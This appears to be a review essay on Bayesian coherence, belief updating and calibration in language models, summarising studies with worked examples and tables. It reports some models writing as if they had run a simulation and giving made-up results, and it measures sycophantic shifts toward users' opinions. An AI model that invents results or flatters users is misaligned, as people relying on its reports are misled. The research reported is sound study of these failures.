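In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), as Filbry and colleagues summarize it, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that a system which samples the probabilities it states cannot be ideally rational. Sampling can make those probabilities inconsistent. If a model answers 55% or 65% at random for some event, and independently answers 35% or 45% at random for its opposite, then half of the time the two answers will not add up to 100%.

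The best reply is to treat the model's belief as the average of its possible answers. The model's weights and the prompt determine how probable each answer is, so this average stays fixed even though samples vary. In the example, the averages are 60% and 40%, which are coherent. Chlon and colleagues similarly called models Bayesian "in expectation". On this view, sampling only adds noise when we measure the belief.

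This reply refutes the claim that sampling makes coherent beliefs impossible, but it doesn't help a user who acts on a single answer. Temperature controls the randomness of sampling, but setting it to zero doesn't reliably avoid the problem. *Same Place, Different Answer* reports that even at zero, GPT-5.4 gave the same population estimate in every run for only 13% of areas.

For most of the models tested, even the averaged answers don't appear to be coherent. Averaging five answers from GPT-OSS-120B improved its coherence only modestly. In four of Potash's seven models, contradictions remained after a correction for noise, though they were small in GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to having coherent averages. Its estimated lasting contradiction was zero, although the data are also compatible with one of three or four percentage points.

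## Do models change their minds by the right amount?

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two coins a probability of 0.5 before any flips, and still does after seeing heads, heads, tails. The probabilities are coherent both times, but the forecaster has ignored the evidence. Bayes' rule also determines how far a belief should move. To test whether a model's beliefs move that far, researchers need the correct posterior, which they get in two ways.

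### Two standards for an update

The size of an update is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses. In this form, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log(P(A | e) / P(B | e)) = log(P(A) / P(B)) + log(P(e | A) / P(e | B))

The last term is the weight of the evidence. Each head adds ln(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98, to the log-odds of coin A, and each tail subtracts 1.25. Equal priors give log-odds of 0, so heads, heads, tails brings them to 0.71, or the posterior of 0.67. A forecaster who under-reacts by moving half as far ends at 0.35, a probability of 0.59, while one who over-reacts by moving twice as far ends at 1.42, a probability of 0.81.

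This example uses the task's posterior, because the description of the coins supplies the prior and the likelihoods. An experimenter can instead get both from the model, combine them by Bayes' rule to compute the model's own posterior, and compare that with the model's answer. If a model wrongly treats coin B as fair, its own posterior for coin A is 0.51. An answer of 0.51 then looks like an under-reaction by the task's standard, but it is the correct update given the model's likelihoods. An answer of 0.67 would match the task's posterior but be inconsistent with those likelihoods.

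Researchers can calculate a task's posterior only if the task fully specifies the probabilities, and most questions don't. They can calculate the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods for almost any question, but the model's updated belief can match that posterior perfectly even if its likelihoods are absurd.

### Under-reaction in base models

Imran and colleagues compared base models with their own posteriors, using token probabilities. GPT-4o wrote the test items for ten categories, each with at least five classes, twenty pieces of evidence and three conversation histories. For every pair of classes, Imran and colleagues computed two numbers:

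expected update = log(P(e | class 1) / P(e | class 2))

observed update = log(P(class 1 | e) / P(class 2 | e)) − log(P(class 1) / P(class 2))

For a perfect Bayesian the two are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them across 6,460 cases. It was positive for every model and rose with size:

| Base model | Parameters | Coherence coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
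|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.2 billion | 0.51 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would get a perfect score of 1. The gradient measures how much the observed update grows when the expected one grows by one unit, and it was below 0.5 for all the models in the table. With a gradient of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 3. Even the best model moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of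 the time.

Some of this apparent under-reaction may come from how it was measured. Imran and colleagues found that the gradient was lower when the evidence was less probable text. Token probabilities also reflect wording, so the expected updates are probably quite noisy, which flattens the gradient.

The choice of measure may also explain why studies disagree about whether Bayesian consistency improves with scale. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest this was because the study measured the size of the errors, which can penalize a model for making more confident predictions.

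When post-trained models state probabilities, their posteriors also differ from those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked six such models about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The models stated a prior for a claim, the likelihood of some evidence if the claim was true and if it was false, and a posterior. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between the stated posterior and the one Bayes' rule gives was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 45 for Mistral-7B, with the others in between. Model size made little difference.

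In games, models must keep updating their beliefs over many rounds. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to models' stated beliefs and to beliefs read from inside the network. In early rounds, updates to the internal beliefs were much closer to Bayesian than updates to the stated ones, but both got worse as play went on. The internal coefficient fell below half its initial value by the third turn of a poker variant. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 beliefs stated by Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker with the task's posterior. The model's estimates were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's bets implied together. The model also neglected how common the different kinds of hand are.

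### When the wrong update gives the better answer

A larger deviation from Bayes' rule does not always mean a worse answer. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as an information processing rule, which takes in a prior and some evidence and returns a new belief. The paper's information processing gap measures how far that belief is from the Bayesian update. Filbry and colleagues describe the method as using KL divergence to compare the model's beliefs about four hypotheses with the product of its own priors and likelihoods.

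The statistician Zellner had analysed information processing rules in 1988. If q is the new belief, his measure of lost information is

loss = average of [log q(h) + log P(e)] − average of [log P(h) + log P(e | h)]

where both averages weight each hypothesis h by q(h). The first average is the information that comes out of the procedure and the second is the information that goes in. The difference equals the KL divergence between q and the Bayesian posterior, so only Bayes' rule has a loss of zero. For the forecasters who moved half as far and twice as far as the three flips justified, the loss is 0.015 and 0.045. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) stresses that this kind of loss measures coherence with the prior and likelihood, and not closeness to the truth.

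Chen and colleagues tested several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often did better on tasks that depended on the updated beliefs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

For example, suppose a model thinks that coin B lands heads 5% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. After one head, the model's likelihoods imply a posterior of 0.94 for coin A, but the correct posterior is 0.73. If the model answers 0.75, its answer is nearly correct, despite a gap of 0.19 from the posterior its likelihoods imply. An exact calculation from those likelihoods would have closed the gap but given 0.94, a much worse answer.

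Another possibility is that the model's knowledge is fine but the likelihoods it states don't reflect that knowledge accurately. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, give an example that fits this reading. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. In at least 99% of trials, the models said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. Under Bayes' rule, that likelihood implies a 100% probability that the surgeon is the doctor, whatever the prior. Claude gave this answer in all 210 sessions that asked for the likelihoods first. When the likelihoods came last, its median answer was 95%. That contradicts the 0% it went on to state, but it is more sensible because it allows for the description of the surgery being loose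 or mistaken.

Forecasting real events gives a similar result. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web and, after each search, uses its judgement to update a probability and a summary of the evidence for and against. Forecasts were less accurate when the model instead estimated likelihoods and Murphy combined them by Bayes' rule. Overlapping evidence could be one reason. If three articles repeat the same rumour and the model estimates that each triples the odds of the event, multiplying the estimates raises the odds by a factor of 27, when the correct factor is 3.

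Murphy also tested whether a written belief can replace the evidence behind it. A Bayesian who has computed the posterior can discard the data, provided later evidence doesn't depend on them. Using Gemini-3.1-Pro, Murphy compared an agent that kept its full history with one that kept only its latest belief and search result. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the full-history agent scored 72.7 and the agent without it scored 75.1. The difference is within the margin of error, so discarding the history did no clear harm on these 92 questions. Writing down a belief raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 2.0 for Gemini-3-Flash, but did not help GPT-5.4.

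### Inferring a cause without using it

Many practical updates take two steps. For example, a doctor infers what kind of patient is describing the symptoms, then uses this to judge how serious the symptoms are. Besides the coin task, *BayesBench* tests the same seven post-trained Llama and Qwen models on both steps.

In one test, the model sees 50 film ratings from a new user who belongs to one of four types. It must infer the type and predict the user's rating of another film. The film titles are hidden, so only the numbers help. *BayesBench* compares the model's token probabilities with the task's posterior, using total variation distance, the share of the probability that is in the wrong place:

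| Model | Error about the user's type | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61% | 28% |
| Qwen 3B | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen 7B | 56% | 50% |
| Llama 8B | 62% | 40% |
| Qwen 14B | 51% | 57% |
| Qwen 32B | 47% | 66% |
| Llama 70B | 45% | 53% |

The larger models were better at identifying the type but worse at predicting the rating. Comparing the models with the ideal Bayesian is somewhat unfair, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for a film while the ideal Bayesian had the full distribution. But every model had this handicap, so it can't easily explain why the rating error grew with size. A more likely cause is overconfidence, which also appeared in the coin task. A model that puts nearly all its probability on four stars may be right that four stars is the most likely rating and still give far too little probability to the others.

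A test with simulated patients found the same split between what models infer and what they use. Each patient described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a diagnosis from the internet. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80, yet their judgements of urgency did not reliably improve. Several of the medium and large models did better when the experimenters wrote the inferred style into the question, so they had not been making full use of what they could infer. Even with accurate patients, the models labelled between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies.

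None of the answers in these tests followed any written reasoning, since the experimenters read the probabilities of the answer letters directly.

### What reasoning and code add

Filbry and colleagues deliberately varied reasoning and tools, and used both standards. In their version of 20 Questions, a model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. It keeps a list of candidates and rates how well each fits the answers so far. The experimenters also have the model estimate how probable each individual answer would be for each animal, then multiply these likelihoods to get the posterior implied by the model's own estimates.

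ProteinWorld provides the task's posterior. Each of its five worlds has eight invented classes of protein and six experiments that can help tell them apart. The names and probabilities are new, so the model can't have memorized them, and the prompt states every distribution it needs. A formula gives the exact posterior in the simple version, but the hard version has no such formula, so the practical way to estimate the posterior is to simulate many random cases.

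Filbry and colleagues judged the model's updates alone by computing the posterior that an ideal Bayesian would reach from the model's own experiments. To measure the harm done by bad updates, they also let an ideal Bayesian choose its own experiments and compared the final probability that it and the model each gave to the truth.

Without reasoning, all five open-weight models diverged from the correct posterior after a few experiments in both environments. They ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the truth than the ideal agent, and on 20 Questions the weaker models almost never succeeded. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. KL divergence, the measure used here, especially penalizes models that rule out a hypothesis too early. If the correct probability of a hypothesis is 0.1 and the model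 gives it zero, that error alone adds 1.15 to the divergence, even after the experimenters replace the zero with one in a million.

Three of the models could also reason before answering, which greatly improved their results. All three came very close to the exact posterior in the simple ProteinWorld, where Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. The improvement was smaller on 20 Questions, but Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

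In the hard ProteinWorld, reasoning alone was not enough for the models to reach the correct posterior. They set up the problem correctly and recognized that it had no exact solution, but then wrote as if they had run a simulation and reported made-up results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a Python environment, it wrote a real simulation, and its divergence from the correct posterior fell to nearly zero. A reader who saw only the written reasoning might have found the invented simulation just as convincing as a real one, so a correct derivation is weak evidence that the final number is right.

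Reasoning also helps when models aren't asked for a probability. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, had people and models play a game with four buttons that light up red or green when pressed. Three light up red half the time, and the fourth does 90% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then says which one is biased. Each red light adds 0.59 to the log-odds that a button is the biased one, and each green light subtracts 1.61, so one green outweighs two reds.

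The human players and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both found the biased button in about 61% of games. The top quarter of the people did about 7 percentage points better. To separate the choice of evidence from its use, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have won by applying Bayes' rule to the lights it had seen. Reasoning mainly improved how well the models used evidence, and the best reasoning models matched or beat people at this. It did much less to improve their choice of which button to press, and skilled people still chose clearly better. Models with little or no reasoning did hardly any better in longer games, so they were failing to use the extra evidence.

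### Changing a belief without new evidence

More reasoning can also move a belief that should have stayed where it was. By the martingale property, a Bayesian who leans towards "yes" and expects to feel surer after thinking it over should feel surer already. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for this by fitting a line across many questions:

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

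A Bayesian's M should be about zero. A positive M, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment, means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, relative to the average change. For example, if M is 0.1 and a model starts at 0.3 on one question and 0.8 on another, the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.55 after one step of reasoning and to about 0.67 after three.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read each reasoning step and estimated the belief it expressed. When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. M averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Telling models to think critically barely reduced M overall. When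 two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the scores differed clearly from zero.

M can be positive even if a model's updates follow Bayes' rule. The martingale property holds for averages over what the forecaster expects, whereas He and colleagues average over real questions. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 90% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 10% of the time, good evidence would push the 0.6 up and the 0.4 down. M would then be positive even if the model updated perfectly on each question. But such a model's forecasts would become more accurate as it reasoned, and He and colleagues found that set-ups with scores further from zero made worse forecasts. It is harder to rule out that a model may have the same estimate from the start, but word it cautiously at first and express it fully only later.

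An assistant is sycophantic if it agrees with users to please them. Changing its mind after hearing a user's opinion isn't necessarily sycophantic, because opinions can be evidence. If a user is right about similar yes-or-no questions 60% of the time, hearing that user say "yes" should add ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, to the assistant's log-odds that the answer is yes.

Atwell and colleagues separate the two effects by attributing the same opinion to different people. The model first gives a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion from a named stranger, and then with the same opinion from the user. The change from the stranger's version to the user's is their measure of sycophancy:

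| Model | Shift in log-odds for a stranger's opinion | Extra shift when it is the user's | Effect of the extra shift on a 50% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

A test without the stranger would have overstated how much GPT-4o-mini favors the user, because about four-fifths of its 0.40 shift also occurred when the opinion came from someone else. The two Llama models did not shift toward the stranger's opinion but shifted a lot toward the user's. This difference is hard to justify as a response to evidence, since the prompts gave no reason to think the user was better informed. In real conversations, users often know more than a stranger would, especially about their own lives, so the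 same difference would not always be a fault.

Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy moves a model's estimate further from its own posterior when the model was already over-reacting, and usually moves it closer when the model was under-reacting. This is mostly arithmetic, because they selected cases in which the user's opinion raised the probability, and raising a number that is already too high must increase the error. Still, sycophancy can move a model closer to the Bayesian answer, so a smaller error alone doesn't show that the model is less swayed by the user's opinion.

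Conversation can have a similar effect even when the user states no verdict. *BayesBench* uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models either read the facts one at a time or got them from a simulated poster in a conversation. In conversation, they gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. The bias was strongest early on, and it shrank in the larger models as the facts accumulated. By the end, the conversations had made the models less accurate about posters who were at fault and more accurate about those who were not, so for most models the overall error hardly changed and would not have revealed most of the bias.

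### A Bayesian or a competent user of a formula?

When a reasoning model reaches the right posterior by writing out Bayes' rule, some would call the whole system a Bayesian reasoner. People also need pen and paper for these calculations, and we don't fault statisticians for using computers. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested also did more than fill in a formula. They recognized without prompting that a problem had no exact solution, and better beliefs led them to better experiments.

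One objection is that ProteinWorld's prompt gives the model the hypotheses, the prior and all the distributions, so finding the posterior is only a calculation, though a difficult one. Results are less impressive when a model has to supply its own likelihoods, as in 20 Questions. Chen and colleagues, and Murphy, found that applying Bayes' rule exactly to such likelihoods could make the answer worse. Claude's answers about the surgeon also depended on whether it had already written down the likelihoods, which would not affect a Bayesian's posterior.

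The distinction matters most when nobody has asked the model to calculate, because skill with the formula helps only if the model applies it. Much of the evidence an assistant receives doesn't look like a probability problem. It might be an odd instruction in an email, a test that passes too easily, or a detail that suggests a user is lying. To respond correctly, the model must notice that the evidence bears on some hypothesis and give it suitable weight, often while working on something else.

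In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) looked for this kind of unprompted updating in perception. They asked nine models to estimate lengths, positions and distances from text, images or both, with reasoning switched off where possible. The best way to combine two independent, unbiased estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. If the estimates from images have four times the variance of those from text, the text estimates should get 80% of the weight.

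More accurate models generally behaved in a more Bayesian way. For instance, they relied more on the typical range of answers when the experimenters blurred the images. But GPT-5 Mini, whose reasoning could be reduced but not turned off, was nearly perfect with text yet combined text and images inefficiently. Ma and colleagues scored only whether each change in weighting was in the right direction, so a good score doesn't mean the change was the right size.

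Asking a model for a probability is therefore an incomplete test, because the question prompts the model to calculate one. The button game partly avoids this, since players only have to choose a button, but it is still obviously a puzzle about evidence. A harder test would hide the evidence in an ordinary task and compare what the model does there with the probability it gives when asked.

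## Are models right as often as their confidence says?

Calibration tests collect a model's answers to questions that someone can check, record its confidence in each answer and count how often it was right. They don't examine how the model reached its confidence.

### Two measures

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

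ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score, the squared distance between confidence and outcome used earlier, needs no bins. The tester simply averages it over all the answers.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 90% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 60% to the other five, of which two are right. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.15. The first row of the table shows this model, and the other rows show different confidences for the same ten answers:

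| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the first five, 60% on the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the rest | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

The second row has a perfect ECE, but its confidences are useless for deciding which answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the same warning about constant confidence. The Brier score ranks the second row last because it also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. But it also depends on accuracy, so a poor Brier score alone doesn't show that a model is badly calibrated.

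### Why pretraining should calibrate token probabilities

Suppose a base model often gives some next token a probability of 0.7, but the token follows in only 60% of those cases. Lowering all these forecasts to 0.6 would reduce their average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should produce this improvement, because the network only has to detect its own 70% forecasts and lower them.

Calibration is therefore a much weaker requirement than matching the posterior predictive. If coins from the drawer land heads 55% of the time on average, someone who draws a new coin for each forecast and always gives heads a probability of 0.55 is perfectly calibrated, even if they ignore every earlier flip of that coin.

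The argument applies directly to multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer. It applies less easily to open questions, where the probability of one answer is split among its different wordings. Log loss calibrates the probability of each exact string, not the probability that the answer is correct.

Stated confidence is further removed from the training objective. When a base model completes the sentence "I am ...% sure", log loss rewards it for predicting the number a writer would put there. That number reflects the writer's knowledge, and nothing in the pretraining loss ties it to how often the model is right.

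Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, then asked it whether the answer was true and measured the probability of the token "True". That probability was well calibrated when the prompt contained examples of the task, and less so without them. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of question, but were poorly calibrated there.

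Researchers often cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as early evidence that base models are well calibrated and that post-training undoes this. The report also found that GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, so a loss of knowledge is an unlikely cause of the worse calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 was much worse calibrated than GPT-4 on multiple-choice material from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average token probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

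### Calibrated on meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether base models are also calibrated on open questions when different wordings of the same answer are counted together. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. For maths, a program usually extracted the final answer, and in other cases a second language model did the grouping. They took the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses amount to "Paris", the model answers Paris with 70% confidence.

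Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about 70% forecasts to groups of responses that share a meaning. Suppose the largest group is right only 60% of the time on questions where it has 70% of the probability. Multiplying the probability of every response in that group by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to total 1, would lower the confidence to 60% and reduce the log loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its log loss.

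A network writes one token at a time, so to make such an adjustment, it would have to start shifting probability at the first token. It would therefore need to estimate beforehand how likely its answer is to have each meaning, though not which answer is correct. With that estimate, the adjustment is easy to compute. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that pretraining should then already have made it, but they prove only weaker versions of this claim.

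The theory makes three predictions. Base models that answer immediately should be calibrated, whether they reply in a word or a sentence. Models post-trained on rewards or preferences may not be, because they no longer minimize log loss. Models that write out a chain of thought may not be either, because they usually can't predict their answer before they start reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered immediately were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated and typically overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning, which still uses log loss, stayed much better calibrated than a version that was also trained on pairs of preferred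 and rejected answers.

Chain of thought made base models underconfident on maths. If 60% of a model's attempts at each problem reach the right answer, the most common answer is always right but has a confidence of only 60%.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly. For each of several Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on could learn this easily, the model was well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues say the theory covers only questions similar to the pretraining text, and they expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on that set, but in that test the model was shown lettered answer options.

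### What post-training changes

In the earlier coin example, a reward for correct guesses could move a forecast from 0.635 to 0.96. The same pressure applies to a model's stated confidence when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward based only on correctness gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an honest "I don't know" the same reward as a confident mistake.

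Post-trained models differ from base models in another way, which earlier studies had not separated from the training. They usually receive text in a chat template, a format with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and ran the post-trained models both with and without the template. The table gives the ECE of the token probabilities, counting all four options:

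| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training accounts for about five-sixths of the average increase and the template for the rest. Accuracy rose in both steps, by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points on average. The comparison treats post-training as a single step, so it can't show which stage of post-training causes the increase. Results from the Mistral family suggest that the cause is preference learning, but that is only one family.

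Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then measured the models' confidence in each option separately, using a stated percentage, a phrase such as "somewhat high", or the token probability of "true". Post-trained models were again worse calibrated than base models on all three measures. Stated percentages were especially poor, with an ECE between 0.41 and 0.71 for post-trained models in the chat format. These figures are so high partly because three of the four options are wrong, so a model that gave every option 90% would have an ECE of 0.65.

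The template's effect comes from what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. They showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, confidence in the model's "own" answer was 16 percentage points higher when measured by token probability, 18 points higher when stated as a percentage and 27 points higher when stated in words. The researchers presented every option both ways, so the attribution carried no information about which was correct. The gap therefore can't be justified on the grounds that a model's own answers are more often right.

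### Results for recent models

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 post-trained models for an answer and a stated probability on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some required spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a specific word from a well-known book, or for facts the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random with a confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875.

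Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, because it was often very confident and wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence in every answer would have given it a score of 0.143. Its lower score means its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

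ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Among the leaders this rests on very little, since the two scores are equal to three decimal places. The comparison of settings within one model is more informative. With low reasoning effort GPT-5 scored 0.141, and with standard and high effort it scored 0.117 and 0.121.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Across all question sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

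Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and it does not always indicate a fault. A forecaster who cannot tell hard questions from easy ones might state 70% confidence on every question. If half the questions are easy and the forecaster gets 90% of them right, and the other half are hard and the forecaster gets 50% right, overall accuracy is 70% and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Anyone who later sorts the questions by difficulty will still find overconfidence on the hard ones and underconfidence on the easy ones.

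LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, rules out this explanation. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, then guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability, and the question contains the information needed to judge its difficulty. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year range, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year range, when it was 92.0%.

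The reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Their stated probabilities also correlated more strongly with the true ones (0.94 compared with 0.48). The prompt told both groups to reason step by step, so the difference probably comes from training or general ability more than from writing out the steps. LifeEval also suits models that are good at calculation, because anyone who remembers roughly how lifespans are distributed can calculate the answer.

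A test closer to office work gave less reassuring results. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models from six companies answer 41 financial questions, three times each, by searching a folder of invented documents. The folder held either only the relevant documents or many irrelevant ones as well. The table shows the answers to which two of the models gave a stated confidence of at least 90%:

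| Model | Folder | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Relevant documents only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | All documents | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant documents only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | All documents | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.6-sol put all 123 of its answers from the smaller folder in this top range, so its confidence hardly helped a reader find the mistakes. Fable 5 used more of the scale, but the answers it gave with confidence in the 80s were right only about 65% of the time in both conditions.

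The size of the overconfidence is uncertain. With only 41 questions, Fable 5's gap of 4.6 points in the full folder could easily be chance. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as a date in an unexpected format. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers from the full folder had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but a provisional rescoring lowered this to about 50%. Sánchez concludes that many confident errors remain under every scoring, but that their exact share depends on the scoring used.

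The largest overconfidence appears on a task at the edge of a model's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The main analysis covers the 87 that were clearly stated and still open. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of them, but it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

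The model could only list conjectures to which it gave at least a 50% chance, which encouraged high numbers. But even 50% on each of the 87 conjectures would have predicted more than 43 successes, and the model settled only 9. Its confidence was still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use these numbers to decide what to try first, but not to estimate how many attempts will succeed.

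### Why the results differ

Some of these results seem to conflict. Michael and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's stated confidence was about as well calibrated as its token probabilities, or slightly better. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that its stated confidence was far worse calibrated. For the 8B version, the ECE was 0.51 for stated percentages and 0.17 for token probabilities. The two papers asked for confidence in different ways, which can explain much of the disagreement. Michael and colleagues had the model divide its confidence among all the options at once and rescaled the numbers to add up to 1. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had it judge one option at a time, so it could give high confidence to several incompatible answers.

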